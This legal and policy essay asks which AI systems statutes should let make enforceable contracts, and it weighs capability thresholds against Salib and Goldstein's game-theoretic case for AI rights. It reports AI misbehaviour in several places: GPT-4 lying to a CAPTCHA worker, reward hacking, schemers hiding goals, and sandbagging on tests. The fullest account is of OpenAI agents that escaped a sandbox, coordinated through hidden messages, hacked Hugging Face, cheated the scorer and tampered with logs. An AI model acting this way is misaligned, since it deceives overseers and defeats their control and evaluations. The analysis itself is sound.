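# Which AI systems should be able to make enforceable contracts? Criteria for contract capacity by statute

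## What contract capacity is and why AI systems do not have it

Contract capacity is the legal power to bind oneself by a contract, and to enforce it, in one's own name. Adults of sound mind have it, and so do companies. Small children mostly lack it, and animals, machines and software lack it altogether. Some legal scholars and researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) want legislatures to change this for certain AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose that AI systems of at least human ability should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are suits for wrongful harm, as companies already can. Their main aim is to protect people, because they expect AI systems that can trade with people to have less reason to fight them.

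A statute that gives AI systems contract capacity must set an eligibility threshold, the condition a system must meet to qualify. A legislature could base the threshold on how capable a system is, whether it pursues goals over time, whether its preferences are stable, or whether it would pass the tests that courts use for people with impaired judgement. It could also disregard the system's abilities and require a person or company to answer for the system's debts. Which of these makes sense depends on what capacity does and whom the threshold should serve.

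### Personality, capacity and authority

Legal personality is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. It doesn't require a human body or a mind, since a company has it. A newborn baby also has legal personality and can own money left to it by a grandparent, but it cannot sign a lease, so it lacks contract capacity. An entity cannot have contract capacity without at least some legal personality, because it must be able to hold the rights and duties that its contracts create. A tenant who signs a lease, for example, takes on a duty to pay rent and gains a right to occupy the rooms. A statute could in principle let an entity hold only the rights and duties created by its contracts.

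Authority is a representative's power to bind someone else. Suppose a café owner installs software that orders coffee beans when they run low, and it places an order with a wholesaler, whose own software accepts. The resulting contract is between the café owner and the wholesaler. The owner can sue if the beans never arrive, and the wholesaler can sue if the owner does not pay. The café's software has no rights or duties under the contract. It did not need contract capacity to place the order, just as a child does not need it to buy bread on a parent's account.

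Some lawyers would object to the word "authority" here because, in their view, only a person can represent another and the software is a tool, like a vending machine. The objection makes little difference to the café, because statutes already settle the outcome.

### The rules for software that makes contracts

In the United States the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that states enact individually. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it, and it governs cases where an AI shopping agent buys the wrong thing for its user. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that New York is the exception. There, the E-SIGN Act, a federal statute on electronic signatures, covers many of the same issues.

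The version of section 14 of the uniform Act in force in Minnesota, the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, has two main rules on how automated contracts are formed. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the sale. The drafters wrote of the electronic agents "of the parties", which distinguishes the software from the parties.

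An electronic agent in this sense is any automated means of acting without a person's review, so both an ordinary web order form and an advanced AI system qualify. The term is unrelated to what philosophers and AI researchers call agency, which is the pursuit of goals over time by choosing actions that achieve them.

The international counterpart goes further on the question of who is bound. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law drafts model statutes that countries may adopt or ignore. It approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the text, published with a guide as UNCITRAL (2025), has three provisions that matter here:

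- Under article 5, a contract does not lose its validity merely because no human reviewed or intervened in the system's actions.
- Under article 7, the action of an automated system counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on some other procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough, by itself, to break the link.
- Under article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

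If the café's software orders four thousand kilos instead of forty, Article 7 makes this the owner's order. Article 8 would release the owner if the wholesaler, knowing the size of the café, must have seen that something had gone wrong. Under both articles, the question is what the owner and the wholesaler knew and expected, not whether the software understood the order. Replacing the software with a far more capable system would not change this.

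The guide to the Model Law records that businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions, and that the drafters expected AI systems to take on more complex bargaining in time. That change would make article 8 harder to apply, because a user can foresee less of what a system that negotiates flexibly will do, but the user would still be the party to the contract.

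### Why a promise to an AI system binds nobody

All of these rules concern promises that software makes for a person, but they do not cover promises made to the software itself. Suppose a developer promises to set aside computing time for its own AI system to use as it likes if the system reports honestly on the flaws in its behaviour. If the system reports and the developer does nothing, no court would order the developer to keep its promise.

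AI systems lack contract capacity because they are property. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems belong to the companies that create them, and that company leaders, backed by the law, decide what happens to the systems. A contract gives each party a right against the other, and property holds no rights. An AI system could not sue, because only an entity with legal personality can be a party to a lawsuit. It could not keep what it won either, because it cannot own anything, and the company that owns it would be the obvious claimant to any money or computing time it received. If that company made the promise, it has promised something to its own asset. On this account, contracts between people and advanced AI systems are "unenforceable at best" under present law, and forbidden where they go against the AI company's wishes.

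Lawyers distinguish a void contract, which never binds anyone, from a voidable one, which binds until the protected party cancels it. Most contracts that minors make are voidable. The developer's bargain with its system is void (a strict lawyer would deny that there is any contract at all), so neither could enforce it against the other.

A statute that gave capacity to some AI systems would have to make the contracts of systems that missed the threshold either void or voidable at the system's choice. If they are void, a person who paid in the honest belief that the system qualified loses the bargain too. If they are voidable, the person is bound but the system can withdraw. The choice matters a good deal when nobody can be sure whether a system meets the threshold.

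One reason to make a promise to an AI system is ordinary trade. Salib and Goldstein, for example, imagine people offering computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Another reason is to gain the cooperation of misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue goals their developers or users do not want. A company that finds such a system will normally shut it down or retrain it, so a system that can foresee this has a reason to hide its goals or resist. A deal could give it a reason to cooperate instead, provided that it has grounds to expect the other side to perform. A company's word alone gives it few grounds, because by the time the company must perform, it already has what it wanted. The company can also alter or delete the system, and the managers who made the promise may have left. Developers also test their systems with invented scenarios, so a sincere offer may look like another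 test. People usually address such doubts among themselves with a contract that a court will enforce.

Salib and Goldstein, who propose the remedy, concede that an agreement between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. They place their hopes in many small exchanges instead, based on a game-theoretic model of the conflict.

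Even without new capacity for AI systems, a company could make its promise to a third party, such as a charity, that could enforce it in court. This would give the system some protection, but the right would belong to the charity. The charity could release the company from the promise, settle for little or lose interest, and the system would have no legal means of objecting. The system would therefore depend on the goodwill of both the company and the charity.

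### Statutes that admit no system

Four American states have passed statutes that deny legal personhood to AI systems. Idaho was the first, in 2022. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) forbids granting personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. It does not affect cities, corporations and other entities that Idaho law recognised as persons before 1 July 2022. The section is in a chapter on the parties to civil lawsuits, where lacking legal personality matters most in practice. AI was nearly an afterthought in these early laws. Alexander and Caviola (2026), who oppose the statutes as premature, recall that the debate at the time centred mostly on opposition to environmentalism and animal rights.

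North Dakota followed in 2023, when the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* amended the definition of "person" in the state's code to exclude artificial intelligence. An earlier draft would have denied AI systems personhood "or any right personhood entails". This difference matters because contract capacity is one such right. Under the current code, published by Counsel Stack, the enacted definition does not apply where another provision defines the word differently or the context requires another meaning. North Dakota's legislators could therefore grant contract capacity in a single act with its own definitions and leave the general rule in place.

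Utah's statute, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), is the strictest of the four. It bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to, or recognising it in, artificial intelligence, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The ban also covers land, bodies of water, plants, animals, weather and astronomical objects. "Governmental entity" includes the courts and, under the Utah Code's definitions, the Legislature. The Legislature can still lift the ban, because an ordinary statute cannot stop later legislators from repealing it.

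The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, under Utah law. It is unclear whether granting one right, such as the power to make small contracts, would meet this definition, because a judge could read "the legal rights and obligations" as all of them or any part of them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, challenges the statute as vague and unconstitutional on its face in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed in a Utah court.

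Utah also shows that these laws have little to do with authority. Its code contains both the ban on personhood and section 14 of the uniform Act, under the title *Automated transaction*. A Utah café can let software order its beans, and the contract is valid because the software does not have to be a person.

Tennessee is the most recent of the four. The bill that became law there as Public Chapter 781 in April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of every kind from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The bill as filed also defined "life" and "natural person", but LegiList's *SB 837* (2025) records an amendment that removed those definitions. The sponsors had particular events in mind, and the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies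 that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run AI systems for office. These concerns do not include enforceable contracts with AI systems, though the definition applies to them.

According to Alexander and Caviola, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills of this type since 2022, and these four had become law by 1 September 2026. A Missouri bill, summarised in the Missouri House of Representatives' *Legal Personhood*, copies Utah's list almost item for item. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin are mainly about AI. They declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from actions including marrying, owning property and holding corporate office.

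For now these laws change little in practice, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Alexander and Caviola see their main effect as stopping judges from gradually recognising AI personhood through the common law. That effect is uneven, because Tennessee and North Dakota define "person" for the purposes of their codes, while much of contract law is judge-made. A literal reader could find a gap there, though it is hard to imagine a judge using it.

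Each statute is nonetheless an eligibility rule for contract capacity, and it excludes every AI system, however capable or reliable the system is and whoever offers to pay its debts. Such a rule is easy to apply because it requires no testing, and no developer can train a system to pass. But it sorts by category alone, so it treats a shop's chatbot the same as a system that runs for months on its own. It can also be avoided, because none of the four laws addresses whether something that is not a person may run a company. A corporation that let software make all its decisions would still be a legal person and could still make contracts.

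### What a threshold is for

A legislature that wanted to give contract capacity to some AI systems but not others would need a reason for where it drew the line. Three reasons are available, and they favour different systems.

The oldest purpose of limits on contract capacity is to protect the weaker party. The law limits the capacity of children and of adults with serious mental impairments mainly so that others cannot exploit them, and the protected party can usually cancel the contract. Applied to AI, this purpose would exclude systems that a clever counterparty could talk into a ruinous bargain. It assumes that a bad bargain can damage the system's own interests, which is disputed for any present system. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to set a threshold to protect the system, although the company that pays for its mistakes might still worry about the same weakness.

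A threshold can also protect counterparties and the public by favouring systems that are predictable, solvent and easy to identify. People who deal with an AI system need to know that it will perform, that it has assets to pay damages, and that the system they sue is the one that made the promise. The last is difficult to establish because a developer can run thousands of instances of the same system at once. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose blanket bans, accept that badly designed AI personhood could reduce human accountability, and that a powerful system could use property and contract rights to gain wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. They add that a sufficiently powerful system might do so without any legal status.

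The remaining purpose, which drives Salib and Goldstein's proposal, is to reduce conflict between humans and AI systems. For this purpose, contract capacity should extend to the systems with which people most need to make credible deals, namely those whose goals differ from ours and which could do real damage in pursuing them. Nobody has a reason to bargain for peace with a harmless system. Yet the public has grounds to fear these same dangerous systems holding property and contract rights. The exclusion statutes resolve this tension entirely in favour of withholding rights from AI systems. That choice is defensible for a legislator who expects no misaligned system to become dangerous, or who doubts that such a system would keep its bargains, but it offers nothing to one who expects the danger and thinks that deals would help.

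### Four example systems

Criteria are easier to judge against cases, and four invented systems cover most of the difficulties.

System A is a shop's chatbot that negotiates sofa prices with customers within limits the shop has set. It has no goals beyond the conversation. The electronic-agent rules already cover everything it does, since its bargains bind the shop, and nobody has a reason to promise the chatbot itself anything.

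System B is an assistant that can draft a merger agreement or find the flaw in one, but its stated preferences change with the wording of the question. When a user asks whether it would rather have computing time or a say in its own retraining, it picks one, and when the user reverses the order of the options, it picks the other. It could understand any contract, but it is doubtful that it has any settled preference about what it would get from one.

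System C is an agent that manages a company's servers for months at a time. It has steady goals that its developer did not intend, and throughout its work it tries to get computing capacity that nobody asked it to acquire. It could do serious harm, but it would lose an open conflict, though the people who stopped it would suffer considerable losses.

System D has the abilities of System C and runs just as long, but its goals are the ones that its developer intended.

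Under present law, all four systems are property and none has contract capacity. If a threshold for capacity is meant to reduce conflict, that is a reason to admit System C above the others, while protecting the public is a reason to admit System D and exclude System C. Either choice would require an official to tell the two apart, which may be very hard. If System C is what AI researchers call a schemer, a misaligned system that hides its goals from the people overseeing it, it will behave like System D as long as anyone is checking.

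## Capability and power as the criterion

A statute that based contract capacity only on what a system can do, and not on its goals, would not need to distinguish System C from System D. Salib and Goldstein's 2026 argument in the *Virginia Law Review* gives some support to drawing the line this way, because it ties the value of contract rights to the power of the system that holds them. Where the line should fall depends on their model of conflict between humans and AI systems.

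### The systems in the model

Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI systems that have three features, none of which requires consciousness: goals that conflict with ours, the ability to reason strategically, and at least moderate power. They think near-future systems will probably have all three, because the leading AI companies are trying to build the abilities involved.

In Salib and Goldstein's sense, a system has goals if its actions tend to bring about particular states of the world. Conflict arises because people and the system need the same resources, and because people will want to switch off a misaligned system. Salib and Goldstein expect such conflicts by default, since developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI system. Developers instead reward behaviour during training and hope that the system learns the intended goal. In one well-known case, a system learning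 a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Even a system with the intended goal could have a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve anything once it is off. System D therefore has this problem too, though it has much less to fight over.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what others will decide and plan around it. A powerful system without this ability would not foresee that people meant to switch it off, so they could do it easily. A system with it might copy itself elsewhere first. Salib and Goldstein find early signs of strategic reasoning in older systems. In a safety test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 had to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

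### The game without contracts

The model has two players, humans and AI systems, and each can either attack the other or ignore it. For humans, an attack means shutting AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AI systems, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In each cell below, the AI systems' payoff comes first.

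| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AI side does better by attacking, whatever humans do. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had ignored the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

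The numbers rest on the disputable assumptions that a successful attacker takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys a good deal, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein add that present law makes matters worse, because the company that shuts a system down gets its computing power back, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone who might take the company's side. They accept that a different game might fit the facts, and they choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If the real situation is milder, peace is easier to reach without new rights, and the case for contract capacity is weaker.

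Laws that only forbid AI systems from doing harm would not change the outcome, because a system that expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose from a penalty.

A right against shutdown would do better, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose the law forbids an owner to delete a system but lets the owner keep it at work. With the payoffs in the table, an owner who exploits a system that does not fight back has 5,000 to divide with it. The owner can leave the system 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 from leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead, no division would work, because the system needs more than 1,000 and the owner needs more than 3,000. Such a right also lacks credibility, because the owner loses whatever the system gains from it, so the system has reason to expect that people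 will withdraw it.

### How trade changes the game

Trade creates value, while a right against shutdown only divides it. In Salib and Goldstein's model of a single sale, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep their promises and 1 if neither does. If no court enforces the bargain, a side that breaks its promise after the other has performed gets 5 and the other gets 0, so neither performs. With enforcement, each side gets 2 if one breaches, so both do best by performing.

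Each sale earns each side only 3, while a successful attack would bring 5,000 but end the game. If trade continues for 1,667 sales, each side earns 5,001, which makes peace the better choice.

A simpler example in the appendix makes the same point. Attacking first yields 10, and each side gets 4 for every round in which both cooperate. If one side breaks the bargain in a round, the two get 3 and 2, so cheating never beats cooperating. Two rounds of cooperation yield 8 and three yield 12, so cooperating is better than attacking only if the parties expect at least three rounds.

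So the result depends on what each side expects of the future, and it requires that neither side know which round will be the last. If both knew that the tenth round was the last, each would gain more in that round by attacking (10) than by cooperating (4). Each would foresee this and attack in the ninth round too, and by the same reasoning in every round before it.

Salib and Goldstein do not discount for the chance that trade will end for some other reason, and they note that doing so would raise the number of rounds needed. If every sale had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, a side could expect about 1,000 sales, worth 3,000 in total, and would do better to attack for 5,000. In the appendix example, the same risk would make almost no difference because three rounds are enough. The argument therefore depends on how much a side could seize in one attack relative to its gain from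 an ordinary exchange, and nobody has measured this for real systems.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, since a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if confident that the other will. Salib and Goldstein think legislation would be useful here even if it could not change anyone's payoffs. A statute that gave AI systems contract rights would be public evidence that people intended to trade, and a run of small contracts that both sides kept would build trust.

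The evidence from human history is encouraging but indirect. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people, who cannot copy themselves and whose abilities do not double within months. They support the claim that trade can reduce conflict, but give little indication of how long the effect would last between parties whose relative strength was changing quickly.

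### Low, moderate and high power

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three classes. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, however much the systems' interests conflict with ours. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems fall in the wide range between, with abilities that are roughly human-level, within a wide margin. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict would put it at risk. It could also carry out attacks like those available to the most dangerous human groups, such as cyberattacks or the release of a pathogen.

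Contract rights can do the most good for AI systems of moderate power. A low-power system poses little danger, so there is little conflict for trade to prevent. A high-power system can take what it wants, and if the first candidates for rights are of this kind, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They also class as moderate a system that lacks only money or computing power to become a serious threat. Such a system might look weak, but it could gather those resources without legal rights by persuading people to help it or copying itself across the internet.

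The upper boundary is higher than it sounds, because a side that would probably win a war may still do better by keeping the peace. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that either side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it would expect 72 per cent from war and humans would expect 8. Peace would still save the 20 per cent that war would destroy, so both sides could gain from a bargain, though humans would have to accept a much worse one. The reason to bargain over existing resources disappears only when the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

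An AI system may also have a reason to trade with people who are worse than it at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a tax lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant 300 dollars to do it, since half an hour of her time is worth 500. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in preparing the return. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for its own goals.

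This would not work for a system that was short of energy, because people need energy to live and would be competing for it. Whether trade prevents conflict therefore depends partly on which resource a system lacks, and we can't learn that by measuring its power. Salib and Goldstein (2024) had already conceded in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, a shorter version of the argument, that the incentives fail once people have no meaningful comparative advantage left.

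*Against Coercion* (2026) defends rights even for superintelligent systems. It proposes giving them inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need and of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly because they would want protection from each other as well as from humans. Salib and Goldstein's game does not model protection among AI systems, because it treats them all as a single player. Several powerful systems might want property law among themselves, but it is less clear why they would extend its protection to people who could neither threaten them nor offer them anything.

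Salib and Goldstein conclude that AI systems should have rights no later than when they reach moderate power, because rights can do the most good at that stage. They also stress that legal change is slow. Judges are unlikely to depart from the written law and enforce an AI system's contract for strategic reasons, and companies are unlikely to give their obsolete systems bank accounts unless the law requires it. A legislature that waited for proof of moderate power would probably act too late.

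An examiner could in principle test a system for "roughly human abilities", but "some chance of escaping control" would be harder to write into a statute because it also depends on the people guarding the system. The same system could be low-power in a well-guarded laboratory and moderate-power on a rented server, and better defences could move it back to the lower class without any change in the system.

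### Measuring power in a statute

The law already contains one numerical test for advanced AI, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26. Both laws place duties on developers.

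Regulators like this measure for practical reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute as a proxy for capability and risk. The burden on the industry is small because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and they start one only once or twice a year. Officials can also apply the test before training begins. This would help with contract capacity, because people would know a system's legal status before they dealt with it.

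Compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. Developers can also transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

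The laws also leave out inference, the computation a model uses while running. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute. Yet a developer can get much better results from a model by letting it work on a problem for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a score that adds weighted logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, ten times more computation at either stage would raise the score by the same amount.

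Using the combined score as the threshold for contract capacity would create a new problem, because training compute is fixed when training ends but inference compute changes with the budget for each task. A system might have capacity on Monday, when its operator pays for long deliberation, and lose it on Tuesday, when the operator pays for less. To avoid this, a legislature would have to use the largest amount of inference compute that anyone could reasonably give the system, which would again be an estimate.

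A more direct approach is to measure what systems can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Time horizons come closer than compute to what Salib and Goldstein mean by power, because long tasks require planning and recovery from mistakes.

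In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A statute that set the line at a 40-hour working week could therefore not be applied dependably. Horizons near a lower line could be measured, but the results would be sensitive to the method. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which cut the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. A cut of that size would take a system from 214 minutes to about 171, below a three-hour line.

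Any fixed number would also soon be out of date. METR's January figures implied that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate of about seventeenfold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used METR's data at a stricter 80 per cent success rate and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold a year. If a legislature took two years to pass a statute, most new systems would by then exceed a threshold that had seemed demanding when the drafters chose it.

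A time horizon does not account for the setting in which a model is used. A model that completes a 16-hour programming task half the time may be very bad at negotiation, and a counterparty would want a success rate well above one half. The time horizon also does not measure whether the model could escape its operators or would try to.

Developers' own danger levels are based directly on the harm a model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sorts models by what they could do in fields such as cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first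 model at Critical.

Of the three measures, this one is closest to "a serious threat", but it covers only part of what Salib and Goldstein have in mind, because a system could be excellent at breaking into computers and unable to keep itself running afterwards. The level also describes what a model can do before the company adds safeguards, while power in Salib and Goldstein's sense depends on how well people can control the system. The company makes the assessment itself, under a policy that it can rewrite. At present, a company that rates its model Critical takes on extra precautions. If that rating also gave the model contract capacity and the right to own property, the company could lose control of its most valuable asset, so it would have a strong reason to rate the model just below Critical.

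The same incentive affects the other measures. A developer could keep training compute just under the threshold, or submit a weak version of a model for a time-horizon test. Pistillo and Villalobos's *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a frontier model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and spending more on inference. A system seeking legal rights would instead try to score as highly as it could. An incident in July 2026 showed how far AI agents may go to obtain a score.

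### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had lifted the usual restrictions on dangerous cyber abilities for the test.

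The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how they began leaving each other messages during training in May, using Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on 8 July agents began hiding messages in its directory names. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided large problems into smaller tasks, and assigned them to one another. About 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

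The agents were trying to get a good result on the test. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and looked for the answers elsewhere or tried to deceive the scoring software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work for METR at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

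Two of Salib and Goldstein's three features are fairly easy to find here. The agents reasoned strategically about the scorer and each other. Their goals also conflicted with what OpenAI and Hugging Face wanted, though only narrowly, since the test had given them the aim of scoring well. The agents often understood that they were going too far. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that recognised the attack as "outside intended scope" and carried on because its peers were doing it. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

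It is harder to decide whether the incident shows moderate power. People can reliably control low-power systems, and Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. OpenAI did not have that kind of control in July. It had already repaired the channel that its agents were using, but the agents replaced it within days. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that current agents will stay inside their testing environments. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

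However, people won without great difficulty once they understood what was happening. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over two and a half days. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of which allowed them only to read data. This was a serious crime by ordinary standards, but far from a threat to humanity. Eric Brandwine, an Amazon engineer, told SC Media that the episode was less about models going rogue than about the controls around them. That is a fair reading of how the agents got out, but it also means that the controls of a leading AI company were not enough.

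The incident is therefore stronger evidence that these systems have left the low-power class than that they have reached the moderate one. Salib and Goldstein leave little room between the two, because their lower class ends where reliable control ends. The agents had crossed the line on a strict reading of these definitions, but not on a reading that requires a serious chance of large-scale harm. A statute would have to choose between these readings, and the choice would have decided the status of systems that OpenAI was already running.

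The power in this case belonged to a group. An examiner who had tested one agent alone would have learned little about what 1,200 of them could do with a shared message board, so a threshold test would have to cover the number of copies an operator could run together. The agents also tried to corrupt the scorer during a capability test. If a high score earned an AI the right to own property, an examiner could not take the score at face value.

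### The four systems under a capability line

System C and System D have the same abilities and would score the same on any of these measures, so a capability threshold would give contract capacity to both or neither. Lawmakers could not use it to favour the system people most need a deal with, or to exclude the one they have most reason to fear.

A test that required all three of Salib and Goldstein's features would cover only System C. System D reasons just as well and is just as powerful, but it has the goals its developer intended. This test would be much harder to apply than a test of power alone, because an official would have to prove that System C's goals conflict with ours. A scheming system may hide its goals even if revealing them would earn it contract capacity, because the same finding could lead its developer to retrain it. Salib and Goldstein use the three features to describe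 which systems are dangerous, and they would extend rights to highly capable systems in general.

System B, an assistant that can find the flaw in a merger agreement, has probably had as much training compute as almost any other model, and it might also reach a high danger level. A compute threshold would give it contract capacity even though it has no settled preference about what it would receive. Its time horizon might be shorter if changes in wording also disrupted its work, but METR's tasks do not test for that.

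System A could qualify if the statute set its line by the underlying model, even though a chatbot that haggles over sofas seems to threaten no one. The shop may have built it on a large general model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Compute thresholds and danger levels apply to that model, which can run a sofa shop's chatbot in one place and manage a company's servers for months in another. To exclude System A, the statute would have to judge each system as its operator runs it, including its tools, running time and freedom to act, and an operator can change all of these in an afternoon.

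## Whether a capability threshold rewards the most dangerous systems

Under a capability threshold, System C would get contract capacity partly because it is able to do serious harm. This is the basis of an objection to the whole approach, which has three premises:

1. Contract capacity is valuable, either to the system that has it or to the people who control that system.
2. The more harm a system could do, the more likely it is to meet the threshold.
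3. Developers and AI systems respond to incentives.

If all three are true, the statute encourages developers to build dangerous systems, and it encourages systems to become dangerous or to appear so.

The second premise is the hardest to deny. It holds by design for developers' danger levels, and roughly for training compute and time horizons. A drafter could test harmless skills such as bookkeeping instead, but the planning and persistence that make System C good at managing servers would also make it good at breaking into them. Salib and Goldstein want the link anyway, because they would give AI systems rights by the time those systems can threaten people. The other two premises are more doubtful and hold to different degrees for developers and for AI systems.

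### Who would respond to the reward

A developer that would lose control of a qualifying model would rather keep its models below the threshold. The incentive would reverse if the statute made the system liable for its own debts but left the developer in control. A company could then have System C sign risky contracts and leave the creditors to sue a party with no money. Alexander and Caviola accept that legislators might write a law on AI status that shields developers. They also warn that one company could create very large numbers of digital persons by copying its agents. Their concern is votes, but a company could also spread debts across the copies. A statute can prevent this by specifying who pays when a system cannot, and it would need to do so wherever it set the threshold.

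AI systems have little control over how capable they become, because their developers decide how to train them, but they can affect their test scores. A system that wanted contract capacity would try to score well, while one that expected a high score to bring closer monitoring would have a reason to score badly. Experiments have shown that AI models can deliberately underperform on capability tests when they have a reason to. A threshold based on test scores would therefore encourage systems to make their scores misleadingly high or low.

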